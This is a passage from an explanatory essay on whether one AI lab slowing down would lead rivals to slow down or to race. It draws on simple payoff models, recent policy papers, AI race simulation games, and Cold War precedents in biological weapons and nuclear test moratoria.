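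Convincing proof that a lab has slowed can persuade a rival that is ahead to slow down too, but it would persuade a rival that is behind to race. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability q that the other lab has really slowed. If the rival is ahead, racing adds 10q + 30(1 − q) points to its chance of winning, which is below 20 only when q is above one half. If it is behind, racing adds 30q + 10(1 − q) points, which rises above 20 when q passes one half. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, reaches a related result in a more general model. The more the teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger, because a team that knows it is close behind will take more risks to catch up.

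If the rival cared more about an accident, with H at 40, it would slow down in all four cases. The results would also change if each lab could promise to stay slow only while the others did. A lab that raced would then gain only a short lead before the others resumed. But each lab would have to detect a breach soon enough to respond, and a six-week difference in timing is hard to see from outside.

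A leading lab's delay could slow the rivals that copy it, even if they don't choose to slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models to imitate) and weaker algorithms to steal. The effect would be smaller for OpenAI or Google, which do most of their own research.

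A large advantage in resources also makes waiting safer. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this advantage is more durable than a lead of a few months. He notes that the argument could fail if, for example, export controls break down, or China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. No single American lab has an advantage that large over its American competitors, so the argument is much stronger for a national slowdown than for one company's pause.

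A lab may also refuse to stop because it thinks its rivals are more dangerous. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a lab that believes AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds the AI itself and 60% if anyone else does. If that lab stops and nobody follows, it expects the chance of a good outcome to fall by 20 percentage points. Several labs can believe this about each other, and then none of them stops.

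Role-playing also provides some evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore possible futures for AI. The facilitators report that races in the games were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players risk no money and run no real company, so this is better evidence of how people expect a race to go than of how a lab's board would vote.

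### Two cases from arms control

States have tried unilateral restraint with much more at stake, and historians have since learned a good deal about what the other side thought.

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and limited its research to defence. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, as did the Soviet Union and many other countries. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

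Many of the Soviet officials and scientists involved assumed that the Americans were lying. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement. They had little reason to believe it, because the convention provided for no inspections and a country can hide a biological weapons laboratory in an ordinary-looking building. Nixon had also given up little, since his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with nuclear weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and historian, argued that American intelligence made matters worse by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret US programme.

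The renunciation clearly failed to prevent the Soviet expansion, but it may not have caused it, because the Soviet Union had other reasons to expand. Its leading biologists wanted money for modern genetics, which Soviet science had neglected for decades, and the military would pay for it.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times. In July 1986 Soviet scientists let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near the main test site in Kazakhstan.

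US officials largely accepted that Soviet tests had stopped, since instruments in other countries can detect large underground explosions. But the Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. Officials said the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could do without more for a while, which is the same doubt that readers raised about Anthropic's training schedule. They also had their own reasons to test, such as checking old warheads and developing new ones, and these remained after the Soviet Union stopped. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

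The moratorium had more influence on American politics than on the American test schedule. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests, but it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991. This time the United States did stop. It held its last test in September 1992, the same month Congress imposed its own moratorium. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States had much less need for new warheads, so it is hard to say how much of the change was a response to Gorbachev.
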